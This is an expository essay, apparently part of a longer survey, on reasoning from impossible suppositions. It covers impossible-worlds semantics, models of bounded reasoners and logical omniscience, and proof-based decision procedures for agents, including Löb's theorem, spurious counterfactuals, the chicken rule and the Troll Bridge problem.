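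The study is weaker evidence against vacuism. About half of those who classified fractional rabbits thought them metaphysically possible, so they did not regard the conditionals as counterpossibles. Williamson also agrees that people reject many counterpossibles. McLoone and colleagues reply that our habits cannot be misleading us when the inference is sound mathematics. But the mathematics shows only that the population survives under the model's assumptions. Participants still need the step that Williamson questions to conclude that the conditional about extinction is false.

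The experiment also provides little evidence about false arithmetic, because the logistic equation is consistent and only its application to rabbits is impossible. McLoone and colleagues propose a semantics in which impossible worlds obey logic and mathematics, and they say it gives no guidance for suppositions that violate either.

### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak proposed in 2021 that when we suppose that logic is different, we change the meanings of our words. Kocurek illustrates the idea with Pluto. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, partly because the old use would have counted many similar objects as planets. The sentence "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be planets too" is true if we imagine a different definition, but false if we keep the present definition and imagine a bigger Pluto, which would not affect the other objects.

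They apply this to intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "P or not-P" as a general law. Suppose that classical logic is in fact correct. If intuitionistic logic were correct, would the continuum hypothesis, a well-known statement about infinite sets, be either true or not true? The answer is yes if "or" and "not" keep their actual meanings, and such conditionals are then vacuously true, as vacuists say, but the answer can be no if the supposition changes those meanings. On this view, each side is right about one reading of the sentence.

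The proposal avoids impossible worlds, but it can reproduce their effects. An impossible world amounts to a list of true sentences. To reproduce any such list at a possible world w, we give each sentence a different set of possible worlds as its new meaning, and include w in that set exactly when the sentence is on the list. "Not" then stands for the operation that turns each sentence's set into the set for its negation, and the other logical words are treated the same way. These operations are well defined because no two sentences share a set. With the new meanings, exactly the listed sentences are true at w.

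This works whenever there are infinitely many possible worlds. Conversely, any new set of meanings gives a list of the sentences true at w, which we can treat as a world. So for conditionals that don't contain other conditionals, either approach can reproduce the other's results, as long as we rank changes of meaning in the same way as the corresponding worlds. Changing meanings doesn't make the ranking easier to find, and the banknote program's owner still gets ten dollars if the program merely uses "0" to mean 1.

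### Closeness for an agent

An agent can often use a causal model in place of Lewis's ranking of possible worlds, which isn't a computer program. For impossible worlds, philosophers have proposed a few measures of closeness, including one by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno that Williamson describes. On their measure, we fix some background facts, and one impossible world is closer than another if it contains fewer sentences that are formally inconsistent with those facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications that the speaker finds relevant and could know without observation.

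Williamson objects that counting is useless when both worlds contain infinitely many such sentences. Another problem is that if the background facts include the axioms of Peano arithmetic, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a sentence is consistent with them. A program can establish that a sentence is inconsistent by finding a proof, but if the sentence is consistent, the search may never end. A bounded agent could use a short list of sentences and stop searching after a minute, but its ranking would then depend on the list and the time limit.

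Even a short, easily checked list of background facts can rank worlds wrongly. Suppose the background facts are that the program returns 1, that its owner gets ten dollars, and that returning 0 pays five. In one world, the program returns 0 and the owner gets five dollars, so two sentences conflict with the background facts. In another, the program returns 0, the owner still gets ten dollars, and the sentence about what returning 0 pays is missing. Only one sentence conflicts there, so the second world counts as closer, and it is false that the owner would get five dollars if the program returned 0. The program could fix this by leaving the owner's ten dollars out of the background facts, but it would need to know already that the owner's payoff depends on what it returns.

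## Models of agents who do not know all consequences

We could ask which impossible worlds a particular agent has not yet ruled out, instead of ranking them by how similar they are to ours. This question belongs to epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, whose standard model goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In this model, an agent knows whatever is true at all the worlds the agent has not ruled out. Suppose an agent can see that it is raining but has lost touch with a friend. It is raining at all of the remaining worlds, so the agent knows that it is raining. The friend is at home at only some of them, so the agent doesn't know that the friend is at home.

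If W′ is the set of worlds that the agent cannot rule out, the rule is:

The agent knows A exactly when A is true at every world in W′.

Because all the worlds in this model obey classical logic, the agent is logically omniscient. Suppose the agent knows A, and A implies B. Then A is true at every world in W′. No world makes A true without B, so B is also true at every world in W′. The agent therefore knows B, even if the shortest proof of B from A is extremely long. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, grants that logical omniscience is "obviously mistaken" as an assumption about people, and that it seems to be a grave objection to the whole approach.

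The model also cannot represent the suppositions that the banknote program needs. If the program knows the axioms of arithmetic and its own code, it knows that it returns 1, so W′ contains no world where it returns 0.

*Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki 2021), a University of Amsterdam dissertation, divides logical omniscience into several closure principles, because a proposed fix may remove some of them and leave others.

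| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Closure under consequence | If the agent knows A, and A implies B, it knows B |
| Knowledge of logical truths | The agent knows every statement that is true by logic alone |
| Closure under equivalence | If the agent knows A, and A and B are logically equivalent, it knows B |
| Closure under known implication | If the agent knows A and knows "if A then B", it knows B |
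| Closure under conjunction | If the agent knows A and knows B, it knows "A and B" |

Two of the last three are very demanding, although all three look modest. All logical truths are equivalent, so an agent whose knowledge is closed under equivalence knows all of them if it knows one. Under closure under known implication, an agent knows the conclusion of a thousand-step proof as soon as it knows the premises and each step as an "if … then" statement.

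### Worlds that only look possible

Hintikka fixed the problem by letting W′ include worlds that look possible to the agent but break the laws of logic. Veikko Rantala worked out formal models of this kind in 1982. The rule for knowledge stays the same, and each impossible world is again just a list of the sentences true there.

The agent in the earlier example knows that 7 × 553 = 3871 but has never asked whether 3871 is prime. We can put a world in W′ that lists both this product and "3871 is prime", so that the agent doesn't know that 3871 is not prime. Other lists break the other principles. For example, a world that lists A and B but not "A and B" breaks closure under conjunction.

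### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, suggested that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the models that grew out of this idea, W′ contains only logically possible worlds, and a second condition filters what the agent knows:

The agent explicitly knows A exactly when A is true at every world in W′ and the agent is aware of A.

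If only the first condition holds, the agent knows A implicitly. An agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic but has never considered the number 3871 knows only implicitly that it is not prime.

The filter lets through some knowledge that the agent cannot reach. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, describe two students who are asked whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. The proof uses the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles that are not next to it. Only one student has this theorem in mind, so the other gets stuck. But both know the answer implicitly and are aware of it, because it is in the question, so by the definition above both know it explicitly.

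Kubono and Tojo fix this by treating two worlds as indistinguishable if they differ only in statements the student is unaware of. The stuck student is unaware of an intermediate result that the theorem would have given her, so she can't distinguish the actual world from one where this result fails. She also can't distinguish that world from one where the angle is not 30 degrees. Anything she explicitly knows must now also be true in this last world, so she no longer counts as knowing the answer.

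A related approach requires the agent to grasp what a statement is about. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could consider whether England would avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. In their models, the topic of a complex statement is the combined topics of its parts. An agent that grasps p, q and r therefore grasps everything built from them and can't be ignorant of any logical truth about them. The models can describe someone who lacks a concept, but not someone who has all the concepts and hasn't finished the calculation.

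Awareness has a more basic drawback for logical counterfactuals, because it limits what the agent knows explicitly but adds no worlds. Even if the banknote program were unaware of the statement that it returns 1, W′ would contain no world where it returns 0, so the model could not represent what its owner would get if it returned 0.

A model can also define knowledge by an algorithm, so that the agent knows A exactly when its algorithm answers "yes" to the query A. If the algorithm tries dividing only by 2, 3 and 5, it answers "?" when asked whether 3871 is composite. If it also tries 7, it answers "yes".

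Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* reviews a proof that all these approaches can be equally expressive. For any finite list of statements, each approach has a model where the agent knows exactly the statements on the list. With impossible worlds, the agent considers a single world where only the listed statements are true. With awareness, the agent considers no worlds, so every statement is vacuously true at all the worlds it considers, and the awareness set limits its knowledge to the list. The approaches are no longer equally expressive if the agent has to consider at least one possible world, and they differ further once we add probabilities. Impossible worlds, unlike awareness, allow the probabilities of a statement and its denial to add up to more or less than 1.

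Models this flexible do not by themselves limit what an agent knows. Halpern and Pucella point out that the modeller has to explain where the awareness set, the algorithm or the impossible worlds come from.

### Paying for each inference

One way to explain this is that the agent has limited resources. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) attaches costs to pieces of evidence, so its logic can express what an agent can observe with a given budget. A model of the banknote program would need a budget for reasoning instead, because the program already has all the evidence in its own code and only has to draw the conclusions.

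Solaki assigns each inference rule the amount of each resource, such as time or memory, that applying it requires, and gives the agent a limited capacity for each resource. "After the agent applies this rule, A holds" is true if the agent has the rule available and enough resources to apply it, and A is true in the model that results.

1. If an impossible world in W′ lists the rule's premises, add the conclusion to its list.
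2. If the conclusion directly contradicts something on the list, remove that world from W′.
3. Subtract the cost of the rule from the agent's capacity.

Solaki's example adapts a task that psychologists use to study reasoning. Alice sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She knows that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The visible sides are A and 7. She can use modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B", and modus tollens, which infers not-A from "if A then B" and not-B. Alice has 5 units of time and 4 of memory. Modus ponens takes 1 unit of time and 2 of memory, and modus tollens takes 3 of time and 2 of memory.

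At first, W′ contains two impossible worlds. One lists only what Alice knows, and the other also lists "there is a vowel on the back of the 7". Modus ponens adds "there is an even number on the back of the A" to both lists. Modus tollens then adds "there is no vowel on the back of the 7" to the first list and removes the second world, which contradicts it. Alice now knows all she can about both cards, and she has 1 unit of time and no memory left.

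In a richer version, Solaki also ranks the worlds by how plausible the agent finds them. At a given world, the agent has defeasible knowledge of A if A is true at every world it finds at least as plausible as that one. When an inference extends a world's list, the extended world takes the old one's place in the ranking.

Solaki uses these plausibility models for a puzzle about two muddy children, each of whom can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is. One child says no. The other knows that if she were clean, her friend would have said yes. From this she can infer the contrapositive, "if my friend said no, I am muddy", and then use modus ponens to conclude that she is muddy. In standard epistemic logic, she knows this at once. In Solaki's version, she has 5 units of time and uses all of them to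 infer the contrapositive. Modus ponens needs 1 more, so she never reaches the answer.

### A supposition that survives one round

We can use the same method to see how long an agent can reason from an impossible supposition before it reaches a contradiction. Imagine an agent that holds three statements: p, "if p then q" and "if q then r". It supposes not-r, and its only rule is modus ponens. In each round, it applies the rule wherever it can to the statements it had when the round began.

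| Rounds of inference | New statement | Explicit contradiction? | What the agent may conclude, supposing not-r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | No | Only the statements it started with |
| 1 | q | No | q as well |
| 2 | r | Yes, r and not-r | Nothing, because it has to give up the supposition |

The four starting statements cannot all be true, but the agent's list does not contain a statement together with its denial until the second round. An agent with a budget of one round can therefore keep supposing not-r and may conclude q, while an agent with a budget of two finds the contradiction.

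In Solaki's model, a world that lists the four statements drops out of W′ at the second application of modus ponens. If the other worlds in W′ also list the agent's three original statements, r is now true at all the remaining worlds, so the agent learns r at the same step that it loses the supposition not-r. With the memory requirements from the card example, two uses of modus ponens take 4 units, so an agent with only 3 could suppose not-r indefinitely.

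The choice of rules matters as much as the budget. If the agent could also use modus tollens, it would infer not-q from "if q then r" and not-r. It would do this in the same round that it infers q by modus ponens, so the supposition would last one round less.

### Bjerring's dilemma

We could represent the agent's competence by including only those impossible worlds whose impossibility is hard to spot. David Lewis described reasoning in this way in a letter to the logician Graham Priest. He said he reasoned about subtly impossible situations and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand the distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities.

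Bjerring makes the distinction precise in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*. An inconsistent set of statements is blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule yields an explicit contradiction, and subtly inconsistent otherwise. To model an agent that is competent but not omniscient, we want W′ to contain some subtly impossible worlds and no blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring proves that W′ cannot meet both conditions if every world is complete, meaning that it contains each statement or its denial.

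The p, q, r example shows why. Its four starting statements are only subtly inconsistent, because deriving the contradiction takes two steps. But a complete world containing them must also contain either q or not-q. If it contains q, then "if q then r" and not-r give a contradiction in one step. If it contains not-q, then p and "if p then q" give a contradiction in one step. More generally, if a complete world has no contradiction within one step, its statements fit the truth tables, so it is logically possible.

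Impossible worlds must therefore leave some questions open, as the agent's list leaves q open before the first round. Bjerring allows for this but doubts it is easy. A world where "A and B" is true and nothing else is settled seems too sparse for anyone who can reason at all, and it is unclear how much a world may leave open.

*A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, by Bjerring and Skipper, shows that open questions do not help if we also want the worlds to respect simple rules. Suppose every world must contain whatever follows from its contents in one step. A world that contains p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" must then contain q, and therefore also r. Every proof is a series of single steps, so the world contains everything that its contents imply, and the agent is omniscient again. If the worlds need not respect any rules, an agent can believe p without believing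 anything else that follows from it, and the model no longer describes a reasoner.

Weakening the logic that the worlds obey doesn't avoid the dilemma, because the agent still knows every consequence that the weaker logic allows, however long the proof. Bjerring and Skipper point out that such a model would misdescribe a program that generates classical proofs. The program uses classical logic throughout and falls short of omniscience only because its computing power is limited.

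### Knowing what one could derive

According to Bjerring and Skipper, Mark Jago accepts that an agent who is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of its beliefs, but holds that it is never determinate which one. Bjerring and Skipper answer with an agent that believes only p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on up to some last conditional. The agent can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so we know that p₂ is the one it misses.

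Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is dynamic. They leave the worlds as lawless as before and describe separately what the agent is able to infer:

The agent believes A after some n steps exactly when, at every world in W′, A follows from what is true there within n applications of the rules.

If some world in W′ lists only p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", the agent does not yet believe q or r. If every world in W′ lists these three statements, the agent believes q after one step and r after two. An agent that comes to believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two can believe q after four, because it needs those three steps plus one for modus ponens.

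This seems the right way to resolve the dilemma. The model explains how a competent agent can immediately answer "yes" when asked about an easy consequence of its beliefs, without assuming that it already believed that consequence. The drawback is that, in this model, a competent agent does not believe everything that follows easily from its beliefs.

Solaki objects that the number n is arbitrary, since nothing explains why an agent should manage n steps but not n + 1. Giving each rule its own resource requirement is an improvement, but someone still has to find out what the requirements are. Solaki chose the numbers in the examples for illustration, and psychologists disagree about what makes an inference difficult. The problem is smaller for a computer program, because its designer can measure how much time and memory each step takes.

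Solaki also finds it unclear how an agent with inconsistent beliefs would fare. Bjerring and Skipper let the user decide whether the agent's rules include explosion, and this choice affects the p, q, r example if we treat the supposition like a belief. With explosion, the agent can conclude anything after three steps, two of modus ponens and one of explosion. Otherwise, the agent can hold both r and not-r and go on reasoning, whereas in Solaki's model the world would already have been removed.

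### Supposing a different output

In all these models, the agent adds statements as it reasons and never withdraws one to make room for a supposition. In the banknote example, suppose the agent believes that the code tells the program to return 1, and has a budget of one round. If it then supposes that the owner doesn't get the ten dollars, it concludes that the program returns 1 and the owner doesn't get the money. That may be what would have happened, because the payment failed, but the program might instead have returned 0. The model gives the first answer only because the agent keeps everything it held before.

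To make a decision, the program has to suppose not-q. We add the premise "if not-q, the owner gets five dollars". A single round of modus ponens then gives both the five dollars and q, so the program finds the payoff and refutes the supposition at the same time. If it instead takes one step at a time and derives the five dollars first, it has the answer it needs after one step and a contradiction after two. A more complicated program might need millions of steps to derive its own output, so it could explore the supposition for much longer, but its conclusions would still depend on which steps it took first.

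Step-counting models can therefore establish which suppositions an agent can hold at a given budget without running into a contradiction, but they need an added rule to establish what would be the case if a supposition were true. Treating worlds as closer if they take longer to refute is not enough. Suppose the program returns 0 in two worlds, but the owner gets five dollars in one and still gets ten in the other. If both worlds also list p, "if p then q" and "not q", modus ponens refutes each of them in one step, so the rule makes them equally close.

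Plausibility models come closer to supplying a rule. Solaki notes that they can define conditional belief, which is what an agent believes given further information. The usual definition is that the agent believes B given A if B is true at the most plausible worlds where A is true. If the ranking includes impossible worlds, this can give a definite answer even when A is impossible. But the modeller has to supply the ranking, and must already have put the world with the five dollars above the one with the ten. Conditional belief also treats the supposition as evidence, as in "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", whereas the program has to work out what its choice would cause.

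Once the agent has refuted a supposition, the ranking contains no world where it is true. As with the epistemic criterion, the program's owner can't use the model afterwards to find out what returning 0 would have earned. The owner could use a copy of the model from before the program computed its output, but would have to decide how far back to go and which later discoveries to carry over.

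## Searching for proofs of what each action would bring

An agent could rely on proofs alone, without ranking worlds or choosing cuts. It would search for a proof of what each possible action would lead to, then take the action with the best proven result.

Soares and Fallenstein describe one such procedure, which they call proof-based updateless decision theory. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Before taking its actual observations into account, an agent that follows this theory chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe. The agent also treats its choice as determining what its algorithm returns wherever that algorithm runs.

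The proof-based version starts with the source code of the agent and of its environment, a list of policies, and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. Let A be the policy that the agent's code selects and E the outcome that the environment's code produces.

1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. Go through the policies in order, checking for each whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A is this policy, then E is this outcome".
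3. Return the first policy that passes the check.
4. If none passes, move to the next outcome and repeat step 2.
5. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

The "if … then" in step 2 is the ordinary conditional of classical logic, written →, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The check covers proofs of every length, so no ordinary program could always complete it. The agent needs an oracle like the ones in the theory of relative computability. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy rather than build a practical program.

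Suppose the banknote program runs this search, trying 0 (take the five) before 1 (take the ten). The best outcome is ten dollars, so it first checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "A = 0 → E = 10". The environment pays five dollars for 0, and there is no such proof. The program then checks "A = 1 → E = 10", which follows directly from the environment's code, and returns 1.

The first check could have gone wrong because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Peano arithmetic could have proved "A = 0 → E = 10" by proving that the program doesn't return 0. Whether it can prove this depends on the program's code.

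Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail problem to show the appeal of the method. A researcher who has a copy of an agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if the code shows that the agent will pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. Refusing is the only action that can be proved to lead to 0. The researcher's prediction depends on the same code, so if the code refuses, the researcher predicts a refusal and does not release the virus. The proof establishes where in the environment the agent's code matters, so the agent does not have to be told.

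The method does not help when no policy has a provable outcome, for example when the payoff depends on a coin toss. An agent that uses it can also do worse than a weaker opponent. In a game that the programmer Vladimir Slepnev devised, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. Otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The agent proves that the human will do this, so it writes 1 and gets $1 while the human gets $9.

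### A program that always returns Low

We can also use the search to find what would have been best for another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program whose only instruction is to return Low. The outcome is worth 3 if the program returns High, 2 if it returns Med and 1 if it returns Low.

Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program does not return High or Med. By explosion, it also proves "A = Med → E = 3", "A = High → E = 3" and every other claim about those two policies' payoffs. The search looks for a payoff of 3 first. Since "A = Low → E = 3" has no proof, the search returns whichever of High and Med comes earlier in the list. It therefore returns High, the correct answer, only if High happens to be listed before Med.

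The same thing happens with a complicated program, which also returns only one policy, if Peano arithmetic can prove which one. So the problem isn't limited to programs this simple, for which it may seem unfair to ask what would happen if they "chose" High. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and how complicated a decision procedure has to be before the question makes sense.

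### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 shows how a program that searches for proofs about itself can go wrong even if it can't work out its own output before it decides.

Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true. For a particular statement P, we might expect Peano arithmetic to be able to prove a small part of this, namely "if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P". Löb's theorem says that it can do so only if it also proves P. With □P standing for "Peano arithmetic proves P":

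If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that neither Peano arithmetic nor any consistent theory formed by adding an axiom to it can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P.
2. Add not-P as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that Peano arithmetic does not prove P.
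3. Peano arithmetic fails to prove P exactly when not-P can be added without contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.
5. Adding not-P therefore produces a contradiction, so Peano arithmetic proves P.

To prove P, it is enough to prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. This is easy when P is about a program that acts on the proofs it finds.

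### How a program proves itself into taking the five

Demski and Garrabrant describe a version of the banknote program that spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five.

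Let S be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves S.
2. The program finds the proof. Five is more than nothing, so it takes the five.
3. The environment pays five dollars, so the first half of S is true.
4. The program does not take the ten, so the second half has a false "if" part and is true as well.
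5. S is therefore true.
6. This argument uses only the two pieces of source code, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out. It proves □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
8. The program finds a proof of S and takes the five.

(Because the program's search has a time limit, a full derivation uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The second half of S is a spurious counterfactual, a provable statement about what would follow from an action that holds only because the agent doesn't take that action. The program's reasoning contains no mistake, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that further thought doesn't fix the problem. Because the program never takes the ten, it never gets evidence against S.

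They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since a proof can only make this program take the five. A fairer program would look for any proof that shows what taking each banknote would bring, and act on the first it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because the environment's code is so simple.

That protection is fragile. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an environment that does a long calculation before it pays the ten. A genuine proof of what the ten brings must follow the calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof doesn't use that part of the code, so it stays about the same length. If the environment paid nothing after the calculation, the same spurious proof would lead the program to the correct choice.

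Uncertainty about hardware doesn't reliably help. A program that is 95% sure it faces the two banknotes can still apply the same argument to the case where it does. And if it considers taking the ten only by imagining that a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, it may also expect the other effects of that damage.

### When the search applies to itself

The proof of S does not affect the best-to-worst search, because the search never looks for reasons to avoid a policy. A spurious proof that some policy leads to the best outcome could still be a problem, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that it cannot mislead an agent whose own code is the search. If the search returned a policy that Peano arithmetic proves the agent does not select, the agent would select it, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, this never happens.

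They go too far in concluding that Peano arithmetic can't prove, of any policy, that the agent does not select it. If the banknote program tries 1 before 0, its first check succeeds and it returns 1. Peano arithmetic can verify these steps, as *From halting oracles to modal logic* (Fallenstein, 2015) shows for a program of nearly the same form. It therefore proves that the program returns 1, and so also that returning 0 would bring ten dollars.

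This spurious counterfactual is harmless because the search has already stopped. When the agent acts on a proof, the "if" part of the conditional is true, so the stated outcome follows. The agent gets the best outcome that Peano arithmetic proves for any policy. But its other counterfactuals can still be wrong. An owner who used the same proofs to find out what the program would have earned by returning 0 could get an answer of ten dollars. The argument also doesn't help with the program that always returns Low, since that program doesn't act on what the search returns.

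### Taking any action one proves one will not take

Agents that compare the payoffs of all their actions need another defence. Researchers call it "playing chicken with the universe", and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into an agent that works as follows:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that Peano arithmetic proves the action leads to. If some action has none, give up.
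3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 never triggers, because the agent would then falsify a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which proves only truths. Including the step ensures that there is no proof that the agent avoids an action, so the agent can't use such a proof to derive arbitrary claims about what that action would bring (the principle of explosion).

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent may take the second box or both. The predictor runs the agent's own code, so it is always right. It follows from the environment's code alone that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. If Peano arithmetic also proved that taking one box brings $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box, because the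 two payoffs conflict. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Peano arithmetic therefore proves only the true payoff for each action, and the agent takes one box.

The rule blocks the derivation of S at its second line. From a proof of S and the environment's code, Peano arithmetic could prove that the program does not take the ten. A program that follows the rule would then take the ten.

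Another use of Löb's theorem suggests that an agent of this kind needs the rule. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves the agent avoids some action, then the agent does avoid it. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves that the agent avoids the action. The agent therefore avoids it even when it would bring the best result. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) proves that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best result for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

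The guarantee holds only under three conditions. The proof system must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent must have an oracle. Every action must also have a provable payoff, which is often not the case when different agents reason about each other.

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, shows how to replace the oracle with a finite search. The designer must know in advance a length L such that the genuine payoffs have proofs no longer than L. If a spurious payoff for one of the actions also had a proof that short, the two proofs could be combined into a proof, a little over 2L long, that the agent does not take that action. So before comparing payoffs, the agent checks all proofs up to this greater length, and if it finds a proof that it does not take some action, it takes that action. A reader pointed out that a longer check changes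 the agent's code, which might lengthen the genuine proofs too. Nesov agreed that this was possible, although it does not happen in Newcomb's problem.

*Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice* (Gaifman, 1999) had already analysed two paradoxes that arise when a chooser predicts its own choice. It proposed a principle of acyclicity for choices, modelled on the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid the logical paradoxes. The chicken rule instead lets the agent try to prove anything about itself, and relies on how the agent would respond to a proof about its choice to make that proof impossible.

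### The test against causal counterfactuals

In May 2015, a participant in a decision theory workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed testing whether provability satisfies the three properties that Galles and Pearl identified for interventions. In this test, "if x were the case, y would be" is translated as □(x → y), which means that x → y is provable.

| Property | In terms of provability | Result |
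|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | □(x → x) | Always holds |
| Composition | If □(x → w), then □(x and w → y) exactly when □(x → y) | Always holds |
| Reversibility | If □(x and w → y) and □(x and y → w), then □(x → y) | Can fail |

Effectiveness holds because "x → x" is a tautology. Composition holds because anyone who can prove w from x can insert that proof wherever w is needed. This works only if proofs can be any length, so a bounded agent can still violate composition.

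Reversibility fails, for example, when x is "2 + 2 = 4", y is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and w is "Peano arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1". Given x, y and w imply each other, but by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove y from x alone. The same thing happens in a causal loop where two variables must match but nothing fixes their value.

According to the 2015 analysis, reversibility holds exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that x implies at least one of y and w. That is correct when both premises of the property hold. If either premise fails, reversibility holds trivially, whatever x implies.

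Vacuism passes all three of these tests, since if every counterfactual is true, so is every conclusion that the properties require. Passing two and a half of them therefore means less than it seems to. In a causal model, Y[x] is a single value, so an intervention on the flame can't leave the meat both rare and well done. The translation drops this single-value requirement, which is the one that spurious counterfactuals violate.

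### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule stops an agent from using explosion to prove conditionals about its options, but a conditional proved without explosion can still be a bad guide. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (Eisenstat, 2015) gives an example in the form of two short programs. The example was later given a story and the name Troll Bridge.

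An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and staying is worth 0. The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10", and otherwise stays. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument takes place within Peano arithmetic.

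1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves B, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only after finding a proof, so Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10".
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists and that it makes the agent cross. So it proves that the agent crosses.
4. From lines 2 and 3, it proves that the payoff is 10. From lines 1 and 3, it proves that the payoff is −10.
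5. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. So if Peano arithmetic proves B, then B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves B.

The agent now has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. It has no proof that crossing is worth 10, because the two proofs together would produce the contradiction in line 4. So the agent does not cross.

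The agent's choice to stay is understandable, because proving the bridge safe would require proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But its certainty that crossing would lead to an explosion looks wrong, because it reasons as though walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

B doesn't come from explosion either, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent stays. The agent would cross if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, and Peano arithmetic can't rule that out. We can see what happens by looking at its models, the structures in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Others also contain infinitely large "numbers", and in some models one of these encodes a "proof" that 0 = 1. A statement is provable exactly when it is true in every model. The agent crosses only in models that contain a "proof" of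 a contradiction, and in all of those the troll blows up the bridge. These models are the impossible worlds that the agent consults, and they are an odd guide to the consequences of crossing a bridge.

The agent's reasoning can be defended. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which requires proving that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Crossing would therefore be a sign that something had gone wrong. But a chess player who judged moves this way could dismiss a good move because only a mad player would make it, and could believe that only because they had already dismissed the move. The player needs to work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is mad.

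An agent that weighs probabilities does no better if it assigns probability zero to everything Peano arithmetic refutes. Suppose it takes any action to which it gives probability zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. This time the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proves B, the expected payoff of crossing is −10, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and the bridge would blow up. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof of B. The agent would give up a gain of 10 to avoid any loss from the explosion, even one of a millionth of a unit.

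### Implication and consequence

Eisenstat calls line 2 of the proof "causally backwards". The search for a proof causes the agent to cross, but in line 2 the success of the search is inferred from the crossing. An intervention on the gas grill's flame blocks this kind of backward inference by deleting the links from the flame's causes to the flame, whereas a proof search leaves such links in place. It adds the action to everything else Peano arithmetic proves, including the facts about how the agent decides, so the action serves as evidence about those facts.

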